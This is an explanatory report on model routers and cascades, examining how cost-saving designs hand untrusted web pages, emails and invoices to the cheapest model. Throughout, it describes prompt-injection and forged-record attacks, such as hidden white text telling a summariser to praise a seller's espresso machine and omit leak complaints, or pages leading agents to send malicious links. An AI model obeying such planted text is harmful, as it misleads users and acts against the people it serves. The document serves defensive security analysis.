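# Model cascades and untrusted input: when the cheapest model reads the riskiest data

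## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Many AI systems combine language models at different prices. To save money, they use cheap models for most of the reading and expensive ones for tasks that look hard. As a result, text from strangers, such as web pages and emails, often goes first to the cheapest model, and security researchers have begun to ask whether that is wise.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare espresso machines. The assistant finds forty web pages, and a small, cheap model summarizes each one in a few sentences. A large, expensive model then writes the recommendation from the summaries, without opening the pages. One page belongs to a seller who has added white text on a white background, invisible to human visitors, instructing any AI that reads it to call the seller's machine the best on the market and to skip the complaints about leaking. If the small model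 follows the instruction, the large one receives a summary that looks much like the other thirty-nine and contains none of the white text that might have aroused suspicion.

Real products work in roughly this way. In Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI developer Anthropic, the main model gives a question about a web page to a second model call, which reads the page and reports back. The main model does not see the full text of most pages. When Claude Code uses its built-in web-reading assistant for this job, the default reader is a model from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line. Sellers also try to influence AI systems in practice. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-facing servers. They confirmed about 15,400 instructions aimed at AI systems, of which 1,040 promoted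 a product or some other content. About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser never displays.

### What reading costs

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token and about 2,500 tokens for an average web page. Developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. They also sell models in tiers. Larger models generally do more arithmetic per token and so use more computer time, which affects their price, though competition does too.

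Forty average pages make about 100,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's expensive models, reads a million tokens for $4, so the forty pages cost 40 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens for the cheap model, as long as each prompt stays under 100,000 tokens, so the same reading costs one cent. If Haiku summarizes each page in 200 tokens, it writes all forty summaries for less than half a cent, and Opus reads them for about three cents. The total is under five cents instead of forty. Haiku reads about 93% of everything the two models read, including all the original text written by strangers.

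That incentive grew sharply in October 2026. The previous Haiku cost $1 per million tokens of input, a quarter of the Opus price, and the new one costs a fortieth of the Opus price. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that the new price is the same as that of GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

A wrong summary matters more when the system can act on it. An agent is a language model joined to other software so that it can plan and take actions without a person approving each step. Its tools are the software it can call, for instance to run a command or send a message. A component's privilege is what it can do or reach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

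### Prompt injection and trust

The seller's trick is called prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that a model reads to make it act against the person it works for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A developer puts its own instructions and somebody else's text into one prompt and hopes that the model will keep them apart. But the model has no separate channel for commands and only predicts the next token from the text it is given. Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers fixed by marking off the data so that the database engine could never execute it. Training and warning labels make attacks on language models harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop them completely.

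An attacker can mislead a model without giving it instructions. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records in a folder of files that AI agents had to search. One was a notice claiming to correct an earlier record. The agents resisted explicit instructions wherever the researchers tried them, but several of the forgeries succeeded. Forged records are not prompt injection in the strict sense because they contain no instructions, but they reach the model the same way and can do the same damage.

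Both attacks arrive through untrusted input, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. Trust depends on where the data came from, so a manufacturer's product page is untrusted even if it is more polished than the user's own misspelt shopping notes, which are trusted. A document sent by a colleague can also be untrusted, because the colleague may have forwarded it from a stranger in good faith. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, makes this point in its security advice: "The content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender."

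Most untrusted input is harmless. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages in their main sample of 1.2 billion public web addresses, or about eight in a million. That is a lower bound, because they searched for known phrasings. It is also an average over the whole web, and shopping was among the topics with higher rates, even on fairly popular sites. A model that reads forty pages to compare espresso machines may therefore encounter injections more often than the average suggests.

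A system can easily lose track of where its data came from. The summary of an untrusted page is itself untrusted, because the page's author influenced it, yet it reaches the large model as output from another part of the same system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) uses the term "boundary laundering" for one result of this, in which untrusted data crosses from one agent to another and becomes part of an instruction that the second agent trusts. In one test, the user wanted feedback sent to two people about their websites, and one of the sites contained text instructing the agent to send a malicious link to someone else.

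### Difficulty, trust and harm

A task's difficulty, the trustworthiness of its input and the harm an error would do can vary independently, as three tasks in an accounts office show. Reading the bank account number off an emailed invoice is very easy, but a fraudster may have written the invoice, and using the wrong number would send the money to the fraudster. Working out why two of the firm's own ledgers disagree can be hard, but nobody outside the firm has touched the input, and an accountant will check the answer. Sorting incoming mail by language is easy and the mail is untrusted, but a mistake wastes only a minute of someone's time.

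A system that picks models by difficulty will use its strong model for the ledgers and its cheap model for both the invoice and the mail sorting. Anthropic similarly advises customers to use Haiku for simple tasks and Opus for the most complex reasoning. That is sensible advice for balancing quality against cost, but it doesn't take into account who wrote the input.

A task's difficulty also depends on whether its input can be trusted. An honest page is easy to summarise, but one written to mislead the summariser may not be, even if it looks the same. The router, which picks a model for each request, often has to judge difficulty by appearance. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the router works on the same untrusted input as the agent, so an attacker may be able to influence which model gets the job.

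### Readers and judges

The small model in the shopping case is a reader, which extracts or summarises content. A judge decides whether content, an answer or an action is acceptable. Anthropic's Claude Code has both. In its automatic mode, where users do not approve each step, the judge is a classifier that reviews web fetches and blocks those it rejects.

When a reader is fooled, it brings a falsehood into the system, while a fooled judge lets through something that another component produced. A model may do badly in one role and well in the other, so testing it as a reader shows little about how well it would judge. In practice, one model can end up in both roles without anyone planning it. For example, the small model that summarizes complaints is already doing some judging when it chooses which ones to include.

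The entry component for a piece of untrusted input is the first model that handles it. The security argument is about what happens when that model is also the cheapest one available.

### The argument, and what would refute it

1. Cost-saving designs give most of their input to the cheapest model.
2. Untrusted input makes up a larger part of what the cheapest model reads than of what the system reads as a whole.
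3. The cheapest model resists attack less well than the stronger models in the same system.
4. Its errors carry through to what the system says or does.
5. So a system should allot its checking by how far it can trust an input and how much harm an error could do, and not by how much input there is or how hard it looks.

A count of tokens in working systems would refute premise 1 if it showed that the strong models read most of the text. Counting requests would not be enough, because a system can send nine requests in ten to the cheap model and still have the strong one read more text if the tenth contains a two-hundred-page contract. Escalation (passing an input from a cheaper model to a more expensive one) also complicates the count, because both models may read the whole input. In support of the premise, Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as built for high-volume work such as classification,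 extraction and tasks delegated by a larger agent, though this doesn't establish how customers divide their text between models.

Premise 2 holds only if untrusted text makes up a larger share of the cheap model's input than of all the models' input combined. It fails if the shares are equal, for example if untrusted text makes up half of each. It also fails when all the input is untrusted, as in a public chatbot with no private data. Such a system is no less dangerous, but its inputs can't be distinguished by trust, so the part of the conclusion about trust no longer applies and only possible harm can guide the checking.

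Resistance to attack is harder to compare fairly. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, which means little without the number of attempts and the setting. Premise 3 would be false if cheap models resisted the same attacks at least as well as strong ones, given the same task, tools and number of attempts. OpenClaw treats the premise as settled in its security advice, which is not to put weaker models on untrusted inboxes. Yet price, size and age are different things, and in a page-summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, medium-sized models followed injected instructions less often than large ones. The premise could also be true for only one kind of attack, either forged records or injected commands.

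Whether premise 4 holds depends partly on the system's design. Wang and Mannby simulated a chain in which an attacker tried to mislead a worker model, which then reported to a second model that wrote the final answer. When the worker accepted the falsehood, the second model repeated it in 751 of 757 trials. When the second model also received the original source, it made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were as corrupted as before. The premise therefore fails for any system whose later stages check the source and catch the error. It also fails where the cheap model has too little privilege for its mistakes to matter. The whole saving comes from not having the strong model read the source, so the practical question is how much of that saving a system must give up to be safe.

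Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Every system has a verification budget, the money, computation and human time it spends on checking, and moving that budget towards untrusted input helps only if the checks work there. Suppose a checker wrongly flags one honest page in a hundred. At eight injections per million pages, it would raise more than a thousand false alarms for every real attack, and its users would soon switch it off. An alarm is much more likely to be real on pages whose owners have something to sell. The budget also has to cover honest mistakes, which happen on trusted input too and tend to be concentrated where there is a lot of work or the work is hard. If a system loses more to these mistakes than to attackers, checking by volume and difficulty may be the better policy.

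## How routers and cascades decide which model to use

Most systems that split work between a cheap model and a strong one use a router or a cascade. A router reads the request and picks a model before any model answers. A cascade runs the cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls the strong model only if the answer fails. Production systems often combine the two, according to Moslem and Kelleher's survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

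Which model reads untrusted text first matters for the security argument. In a cascade, the cheap model reads everything. A router sends some untrusted text straight to the strong model, but the router itself still has to process that text to choose a model.

### Routers

A router first turns the request into features, which are numbers that a program can compare. Some features are crude, such as the length of the text or the rarity of its words. Many routers instead use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a small language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. From the features, a typical router predicts how likely the strong model is to give a better answer than the cheap one. If that probability is at least a threshold chosen by the operator, the router sends the request to the strong model; otherwise, it uses the cheap one. Raising the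 threshold saves money but usually lowers quality somewhat.

The best-known example, *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It trained routers to choose between a strong model, GPT-4, and a cheap one, Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much per token. The routers trained on about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Some routers also trained on about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. On MT Bench, a test with 160 open-ended questions, the best router sent 13.4% of the questions to GPT-4 and reached 95% of GPT-4's score.

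The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because Mixtral on its own must have reached about 89% of GPT-4's score. The 95% corresponds to a score of 8.8 against GPT-4's 9.3, and Ong and colleagues picked that point because it lies halfway between the two models' scores, which puts Mixtral at about 8.3. On two exam-style benchmarks, the best routers had to send about a third of the questions to GPT-4 to close half the gap, while a random router had to send half. The published saving of up to 3.66 times is also measured against that random router. Sending everything to GPT-4 would have cost about seven times as much as using the MT Bench router, but it would have produced a better score.

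When trained only on the Arena votes, the routers did roughly no better than chance on either exam. Ong and colleagues attribute this to how little the exam questions resemble the ones people ask in the Arena. Such a router learns from past requests, so there is little reason to trust its predictions on requests unlike them.

A router's rules can also sound sensible but work barely better than guessing. In its *Auto Routing Benchmark*, LiteLLM, which makes routing software, tested its own products on three of Google's Gemini models. One product uses rules to score a prompt's complexity, looking for things like code and phrases that call for explicit reasoning. LiteLLM measured the score's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that needed the strong model scores higher than one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the complexity score's was 0.524. On ordinary chat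 it did worse than guessing. The router sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest model, which was good enough for only half of them.

LiteLLM's other router, which uses embeddings, got 82 of 90 checkable questions right, compared with 71 for the rule-based router at the same cost. The cheapest model on its own got 81 right for about a sixteenth of the cost, though a judge model picked the router's answers somewhat more often across the whole test. How hard a prompt looks is different from whether a given model will get it wrong, even when nobody is trying to mislead the router.

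### Cascades

In a cascade, a decision module gives the cheap model's answer a confidence score and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is high enough, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the request goes to the strong model. In some cascades the strong model starts again from the original request, while in others it improves the cheap model's draft.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes the cascade that most later work refers to. One of its tasks was to read a news headline and say which way it suggested the price of gold was moving. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered first. If its answer scored above 0.96, the cascade returned it. Otherwise J1-Large, a second inexpensive model, answered, and the cascade returned that answer if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4 answered only when both scores were too low.

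This arrangement cost a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for everything and was about 1.5% more accurate. A cascade can be more accurate than its strongest model because models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheap model was right, and a good enough scorer will keep some of those right answers.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a cascade could cut costs while matching the best single model. It saved 98.3% on the gold headlines, 73.3% on spotting sentences in which a court overrules an earlier case, and 59.2% on reading comprehension. The often-quoted "up to 98%" is thus the best of three results, on a task with a one-line input and four possible answers.

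### What a cascade costs

The average cost of a request in a two-model cascade is:

*cheap model's cost + decision cost + escalation rate × strong model's cost*

The first two terms apply to every request, and the last only to the share that escalates. (Behind a router, the cheap model's cost applies only to the requests that it receives.)

Suppose a firm gets 10,000 invoices a month by email and wants each invoice's account number and total. At 2,500 tokens per invoice, that is 25 million tokens. At the prices given earlier for Anthropic's models, input costs $0.10 per million tokens for Haiku 5.5 and $4 for Opus 5.5. The example leaves out the cost of output because the answers are so short. Haiku reads each invoice, a second Haiku call rereads it to check the answer, and one invoice in ten escalates to Opus.

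| Design | First reading | Checking | Escalated to Opus | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus reads everything | $100 | none | none | $100 |
| Cascade, Haiku checks | $2.50 | $2.50 | $10 | $15 |
| Same cascade at the previous Haiku price ($1) | $25 | $25 | $10 | $60 |
| Cascade, Opus checks | $2.50 | $100 | $10 | $112.50 |

The price cut of October 2026 raised the saving from 40% to 85%. It also lowered the share of answers a cascade must accept to save money. A two-model cascade saves money whenever that share is larger than the combined cost of the cheap model and the decision, divided by the strong model's cost. At the old price, the firm had to accept more than half of Haiku's answers. Now 5% is enough. Trying Haiku first would save money even if it failed at most of the work, which is a strong reason to expect premise 1 to hold wherever people build cascades.

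The last row of the table shows why a strong model rarely does the checking. The system pays for the check on every request, so a check that costs as much as having the strong model read the input eliminates the saving. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) works through a similar case with three models and hypothetical prices. The cascade cost 9.8 times less than always using the top model when the check was nearly free, but only 1.9 times less when the mid-priced model was the judge.

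Calculations like these can go wrong in two ways. First, many models write long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. In LiteLLM's test, the strongest model cost 37 times as much as the cheapest, which wrote no reasoning, although the list prices suggested a factor of eight. The mid-priced model wrote so much reasoning that it cost 14 times as much as the cheapest, and it got fewer questions right.

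The other is that hard requests are often long. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a router that sends 2% of requests to the strong model, at 25 times the cheap model's price. If all requests are equally long, the system costs 16.9 times less than the strong model alone. If the 2% are a hundred times longer than the rest, it costs only 1.46 times less, and the strong model reads about two thirds of all the text. Premise 1 would then be false for that system. A cascade can't make the premise false in this way, because its cheap model reads the long requests too.

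### Where the confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least compute comes from the model's own token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for each token it writes, so a cascade can use the average or lowest probability in the answer without another model call. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested five such scores, along with several that a small statistical model learned from past answers. In the two-model cascades that worked best, the AUC for telling the cheap model's right answers from its wrong ones was between 0.63 and 0.80. Even at 0.80, a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one in about a fifth of pairs containing one of each.

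Another option is to prompt the model for its confidence in its answer. Moslem and Kelleher report that this confidence matched correctness poorly in a comparison of eight methods, although some cascades get a useful signal from it with worked examples or extra training. Elbakoury and colleagues describe one set of tests with small open models in which 81% of the answers that a model-based checker accepted with a confidence of 90 or more were marked wrong. That figure may overstate the problem because the scoring penalized wrong formatting as well as wrong answers.

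A cascade can also run the cheap model several times and accept the answer if the samples agree. Reading each invoice five times would raise the Haiku bill from $2.50 to $12.50. That is still affordable at today's prices, but Bouchard left such methods out because the extra calls reduce the saving. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if the supplier has misprinted the total, all five readings will repeat the error.

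Many cascades use a separate scoring model, trained on past answers marked right or wrong. FrugalGPT's scorer was DistilBERT, a text classifier that Chen and colleagues describe as considerably smaller than any of the language models it scored. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026) combines a router with a cascade. The router groups requests by similarity and sends each group to the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost. If that model isn't the strong one, another small classifier, ModernBERT-base, reads the question, the answer and the answer's length in tokens. It escalates the request if it estimates a less than 50% chance that the answer is acceptable.

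Some tasks allow a check that needs no model. For invoices, a program could confirm that the account number is present, the date is valid and the total is a number. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a wrong account number passes all of these checks, because they only test the answer's form. A program that compares the answer with the source does better. In the same tests with small open models, a check against the source accepted only 27% of the first model's answers, but none of those were wrong.

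The decision module is therefore often the smallest model in the system. Exceptions include one of the RouteLLM routers, which was a language model with 8 billion parameters, and designs in which a model checks its own answers. But none of these designs has a stronger model check the cheap model's answer before the cascade accepts it. If the cheap model misreads a document, a module that is no more capable has to catch the mistake, often using only the question and the answer.

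### What the theory adds

Until recently, designers mostly found their thresholds by trial and error. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, showed that routing and cascading are versions of one optimization problem. The operator wants the highest average quality for a fixed average cost. The solution is to give each available model a value:

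*predicted quality − λ × predicted cost*

Here λ (lambda) is an exchange rate between money and quality that depends on the budget. A router calculates each model's value once and picks the model with the highest, breaking ties at random. A cascade repeats the calculation after every answer, comparing the value of stopping with the value of running more models.

A cascade can therefore accept an answer that is probably wrong, because a better one would cost too much. In the paper's example, the cheap model has given an answer with an estimated quality of only 0.3. Running the strong model would raise the expected quality to 0.6 and the total cost from 1 unit to 3. If λ is 0.1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the cascade escalates the request. If λ is 1, stopping is worth −0.7 and continuing is worth −2.4, so the cascade returns the cheap model's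 answer.

The usual design, with a single fixed threshold, is optimal only if, roughly speaking, the predicted cost and quality of the later models are the same for every request. Dekoninck and colleagues propose "cascade routing", which can start with any model, skip models and change their order. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, it beat the older methods by up to 14 percentage points. But that experiment assumed the system could check each answer against the benchmark's own correct tests, which no working system has. On question-answering tasks where nobody knows an accurate way to estimate quality, the gain was at most 1.2 points. They conclude that the quality estimate is the critical factor, which means that performance depends mostly on the decision module.

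A cascade of three models has two thresholds, one between the small and medium models and one between the medium and large. Bouchard worked out that at the best setting, each extra dollar spent on the later models yields the same expected gain in accuracy at either threshold. Suppose an extra dollar spent escalating borderline requests yields five more correct answers at the lower threshold and two at the upper. The operator can then improve accuracy without spending more by escalating more at the lower threshold and less at the upper, until the two rates are equal. A search based on this condition came within 0.07 percentage points of the accuracy Bouchard found by trying every combination.

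Bouchard then tested how many models a cascade needs, using eight models, five benchmarks and nine confidence scores. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

A formula from the same paper explains part of this. It gives the accuracy that a two-model cascade gains over one that escalates the same number of requests at random, averaged over all escalation rates:

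*v₁(A₁ − ½) − v₂(A₂ − ½)*

A₁ is the score's AUC for telling the cheap model's right answers from its wrong ones, and A₂ is the same score's AUC for the strong model's answers to the same questions. v₁ and v₂ are each model's accuracy multiplied by its error rate. If the cheap model is right 70% of the time and the strong one 90%, v₁ is 0.21 and v₂ is 0.09. If A₁ is 0.75 and the score doesn't predict whether the strong model is right (A₂ = 0.5), the average gain is about 5 points. If the score instead measures how hard a question is for any model, so that A₂ is also 0.75, the gain drops to 3 points, because the cascade spends much of its money escalating questions that the strong model also gets wrong.

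Measurements on current models show smaller savings than the famous early results. Elbakoury and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna answer 1,319 grade-school maths problems and check its own work in a separate call. OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.1 Sol took over when Luna's confidence was too low. The cascade got 97.95% of the problems right, against 97.88% for Sol alone, at 2.19 times lower cost. That figure would have been 2.70 times if they had left out the cost of the checks. Sol got only 94% of the escalated problems right, because those were the hard ones. Elbakoury and colleagues also trained a router, but on 2,500 new questions it did no better than splitting them at random between the two models at the same cost.

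The same paper reports that published savings range from halving the cost to matching a top model at a fifth of its cost. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that these figures are not comparable because each comes from a setting that the system's developers chose. Not all cascades save money. At its best setting, *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) scored 3.69 percentage points above GPT-5, the strongest of the 13 models it could call, but it cost more in total than GPT-5.

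### What the objective leaves out

All of these methods maximize an average over ordinary requests. The requests come from benchmarks and chat logs, so nearly all are from people who wanted a correct answer. A fraudulent invoice isn't a random sample from these requests, because its sender can try different wordings until one gets through and can even try to influence which model handles it.

Even without an attacker, a high average can hide consistent failure on one type of request. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a strong model that is always right and a cheap one that is right 99% of the time, with all its errors on one type of question about drug interactions. A system that uses only the cheap model would meet a target of 99% of the strong model's quality but get every question of that type wrong. They propose setting a minimum quality for each group of requests as well as for the whole.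 That would help with fraudulent invoices only if the operator could put them in their own group.

The usual objective also counts all errors equally. In Bouchard's experiments, a right answer scores one and a wrong answer scores zero, and most benchmarks in this field work similarly. For the firm with the invoices, a misspelt supplier name and a thief's account number would each lower accuracy by one part in ten thousand. The formulas let the operator use any number for quality, including one that reflects the money at stake, but someone has to supply those numbers because benchmark labels don't contain them.

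Finally, routers and cascades have no variable for who wrote the input. Moslem and Kelleher classify them by the information they use: the request, facts about the available models, the response, and feedback from users or results. Elbakoury and colleagues list the type of task, the stakes, the amount of material and the constraints on the output as the signals that production systems use to judge difficulty. The stakes come closest to indicating who wrote the input, but the user may have written all of a high-stakes request. Most of the mathematics represents a request as a single symbol, *x* or *q*, which covers both a firm's instruction and the invoice it applies to. The decision module receives the text without any marking of which part came from outside.

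These papers set out to trade cost against quality, so it would be unfair to call this omission a mistake. Some also acknowledge what they leave out. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that real applications would also have to consider latency, fairness, privacy and environmental impact. Elbakoury and colleagues do discuss attackers, and advise operators to base routing on information that the application controls, not on anything a user can write. An operator could also add a security term to the framework by subtracting from each model's value the expected harm of an attack. That harm is the chance that someone has tampered with the input, times the chance that the attack works on this model, times the damage. Some routers already include a term for security or risk, and a later section covers them.

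The risk of attack is harder to estimate than a model's quality. A quality estimate can use thousands of questions with known answers, but attacks are rare in ordinary logs, and attackers change what they send once they learn what gets through. For cases where the strong model is mandatory, Elbakoury and colleagues describe a simpler option. A fixed rule sends that model every request in a protected category, so there is no need to estimate how often attacks happen. But if the category is "anything written outside the firm", it includes all 10,000 invoices, and the monthly bill goes back to $100.

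## Where deployed systems give untrusted input to cheap models

Many firms don't build their own cascades. They use products whose developers have already chosen which model reads outside text first, and often documented that choice. The documentation describes the design but not how much text each model reads, so it is only a partial test of premise 1 (the cheapest model gets most of the input) and premise 2 (untrusted text makes up more of that model's input than of the whole system's). It does show which model is the entry component, and in some products that is the cheap one by default.

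### Web pages

In Claude Code, most web pages first reach a second model, which reads each page and answers the main model's question about it. In September 2026, Anthropic described this second model as "a small, fast model". Before the second model gets a page, the program converts it to simply formatted text and cuts it off at a fixed length.

Anthropic called this tool "lossy by design" because the main model's question determines what the tool returns. If the question covers only an espresso machine's price, the answer may leave out a safety recall described on the same page.

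Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, inspected the program as it ran. The small model was then Haiku 3.5, and its system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, was empty. The rest of the prompt contained the page, the question and a request for a concise answer based only on the page. It also had a few rules, mostly about quotation and copyright, but none against following instructions in the page. Shilkov guessed that Anthropic wanted to save money, limit copying and force an attacker to fool two models instead of one. A later section examines the argument about two models.

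In current versions of Claude Code, people who sign in with a claude.ai account get the web-reading assistant that runs on Haiku by default. It is a subagent, a separate model run with its own instructions and working memory that reports only its result to the main model. In other setups, the main model calls the fetching tool itself, and the model that Claude Code uses for background tasks reads the page.

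Some web text still reaches the main model directly. If an organization's list of permitted models leaves out Haiku, the subagent runs on the conversation's main model instead. The main model can also download a page with curl, a standard command-line program, and read the unprocessed text, which Anthropic suggested for cases where the small model's answer leaves something out. Claude Code's search tool also gives the main model page addresses and titles directly, and the sites' owners write those titles, though they are short.

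The default design for web pages therefore supports both premises. Haiku reads the long text, nearly all of it from outside sources, while the main model reads short answers and the user's own instructions and files.

### Why long pages go to the cheap model

Language models keep no memory between calls, so an agent program resends the whole conversation on every turn. A page added to the conversation stays there, and the customer pays for it each time.

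Nishio's *One Web Fetch Ate 28% of Our PR Cost* describes how this happened to GitAuto, a coding agent. The agent was checking whether Jest, a testing tool, supported a certain feature. It opened a 58,348-token documentation page, mostly menus and descriptions of unrelated settings, and the whole page went to Claude Opus 4.6. The page then added about 32,000 tokens to each of the 22 remaining turns. (Nishio does not explain why this is less than the page's full length.) The page accounted for 28% of the agent's cost on that job.

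This is a single, extreme case from one company. GitAuto's page fetches added 10,000 to 58,000 tokens to the next turn, and this page was at the top of that range.

GitAuto put Claude Haiku 4.5 in front of Opus. Haiku reads the whole page and returns a summary of about 200 tokens. Nishio recommends the same arrangement wherever a step produces a lot of text and the expensive model needs only a fraction of it, as with build logs and test results. The advice to send "high-volume, low-complexity work" to cheap models applies equally to a page from Jest's own documentation and a page by an unknown seller.

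Discounts for repeated text have since reduced this problem. Developers can now cache (store) the earlier part of a conversation. On Opus 5.5, caching text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it again costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. The table applies current prices to a 60,000-token page, slightly longer than Nishio's, in an Opus 5.5 conversation that continues for 22 more turns. It assumes that each turn comes before the cache expires and that a summary is 200 tokens long, and it omits the small cost of writing the summary.

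| How the system reads the page | First reading | Later turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page enters the conversation, no caching | $0.24 | $5.28 | $5.52 |
| Page enters the conversation, with caching | $0.30 | $0.26 | $0.56 |
| An Opus subagent reads it and returns a summary | $0.24 | under $0.01 | $0.24 |
| A Haiku 5.5 subagent reads it and returns a summary | under $0.01 | under $0.01 | under $0.01 |

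The third row separates keeping the page out of the main conversation from having a cheap model read it, two decisions that usually come together. With caching, the first decision alone achieves more than half of the possible saving, even though Opus still reads the whole page. That share depends on the length of the job and is about a third if only five turns follow.

Haiku is far cheaper than Opus, even for very long documents. Anthropic charges five times the usual rate for Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, but that is still an eighth of the Opus price.

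### Subagents for searching and coding

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) described Haiku 5.5 as built for "high-volume work like summarization, subagents, and browser use". All three can involve text from strangers. Unlike a model that only summarizes, one that uses a browser also takes actions, and Anthropic found Haiku 5.5 most vulnerable to hidden instructions when it operated a computer through its screen. However, a developer's own products may not use a model in the ways the developer recommends.

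Claude Code's search subagent, Explore, is an example. It searches a project's files and reports what it finds, and it has no tools for writing or editing them. In October 2025, Willison quoted Catherine Wu, Claude Code's product manager at Anthropic, announcing that Explore now ran on Haiku 4.5. Since a release in July 2026, Explore has instead used the main conversation's model, except when that model is Fable, which costs twice as much as Opus to read the same text. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Explore runs on Opus for most customers but stays on Fable for those who connect through certain cloud platforms.

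This change weakened premise 1 but strengthened premise 2. Suppose that in one session Explore reads 300,000 tokens of the user's own code, and the web reader reads 100,000 tokens of pages. When both ran on Haiku, the cheap model read all 400,000 tokens, and a quarter of them were untrusted. Now Haiku reads only the 100,000 tokens from the web, so it handles a quarter of the text, but all of that text is untrusted. (The example treats the user's code as trusted, which is generous, because most software projects contain components that other people wrote.)

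Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, has an Explore subagent that runs on Haiku and returns only a summary to the main agent. In Claude Code, users can create their own subagents, which run on the conversation's model unless the user picks another. If a user creates a reviewer that runs on Haiku and the reviewer starts its own subagents, those also run on Haiku by default, which the user may not have intended.

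Some users let the main model choose which model does each task. In July 2026, Willison (2026) wanted to use fewer Fable tokens before a price rise and told Claude Code to give coding tasks to a suitable "lower power model". Claude turned this request into a standing rule that Sonnet, Anthropic's middle line, would do substantial programming and Haiku would make trivial or mechanical edits. The main model would keep design, auditing and other work that needed a lot of judgement, and would review the cheaper models' work before committing it to the project.

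The rule divides work by the judgement it needs, regardless of who wrote the input. If a stranger posted a public issue report asking for a one-line change to a settings file, the edit would count as mechanical and go to Haiku. The cheap model would then act, by changing files, but it often wouldn't be the entry component. The main model would normally read the report first to decide what to delegate and write the subagent's instructions. Willison's arrangement therefore gives the cheap model more privilege than a web reader needs, but has a stronger model before and after it.

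### Email and support tickets

Triage means sorting incoming messages, for example by topic or urgency, before anyone deals with them. A model that does this is a judge, because its label determines what happens to each message. It has to read every message, and strangers write nearly all of the messages in a public support inbox.

The evidence that cheap models do this work is weaker than the evidence about web pages. It is mainly advice to developers, not a default setting in a named inbox product. Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for building AI applications, includes a router with a cost-saving mode, which Microsoft recommends for high-volume work "like content classification or simple Q&A". *Architecting Cost-Aware LLM Workloads with Model Router in Microsoft Foundry* (syarlagadda, 2026), a post on the company's Foundry blog, similarly lists cheap models for "classification and light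 chat" and the most advanced models for "the hard stuff". Sorting support tickets is a form of classification, so a firm that followed this advice would probably give the job to a cheap model.

Premise 2 would then depend on what the strong model reads. Suppose a cheap model sorts every ticket, and a strong model answers the difficult ones using the firm's manuals and account records. Apart from its instructions, the cheap model reads only customers' messages, while the strong model reads both those messages and internal text, so premise 2 holds. If the strong model answers from the tickets alone, both models read almost nothing but untrusted text, and the premise fails.

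### Automatic model selection

Microsoft's model router chooses a model for each request. Microsoft describes the router as a small machine-learning model, not a large language model, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. The router analyzes the whole request, including the developer's instructions, the user's message, the descriptions of available tools and the earlier conversation. It then estimates how hard the request is and which model would answer it best.

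The router is the first component to process any untrusted text in a request. It estimates the request's difficulty and picks a model. Because the router also works with agents that use tools, that model may then read, judge or act. An agent's conversation history can include web pages and emails as well as the user's words, and Microsoft mentions no signal for who wrote which part. It notes that in long conversations, the latest user message contains most of the information relevant to routing. If that message is "summarize this", the router may rate the request as easy no matter who wrote the document.

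How much work goes to cheap models depends on the mode. Microsoft explained in December 2025 that the default mode, Balanced, picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within a small range of the best one's, for example 1–2%. Cost mode widens the range to about 5–6% and sends most requests to smaller models, which fits premise 1 if work is measured in requests rather than text. Balanced mode spreads requests more widely, so it doesn't clearly fit the premise. Quality mode always picks the best model for the prompt, and Microsoft recommends it for legal review and medical summaries. That advice accounts for the harm an error could do, but not for whether the input is trustworthy.

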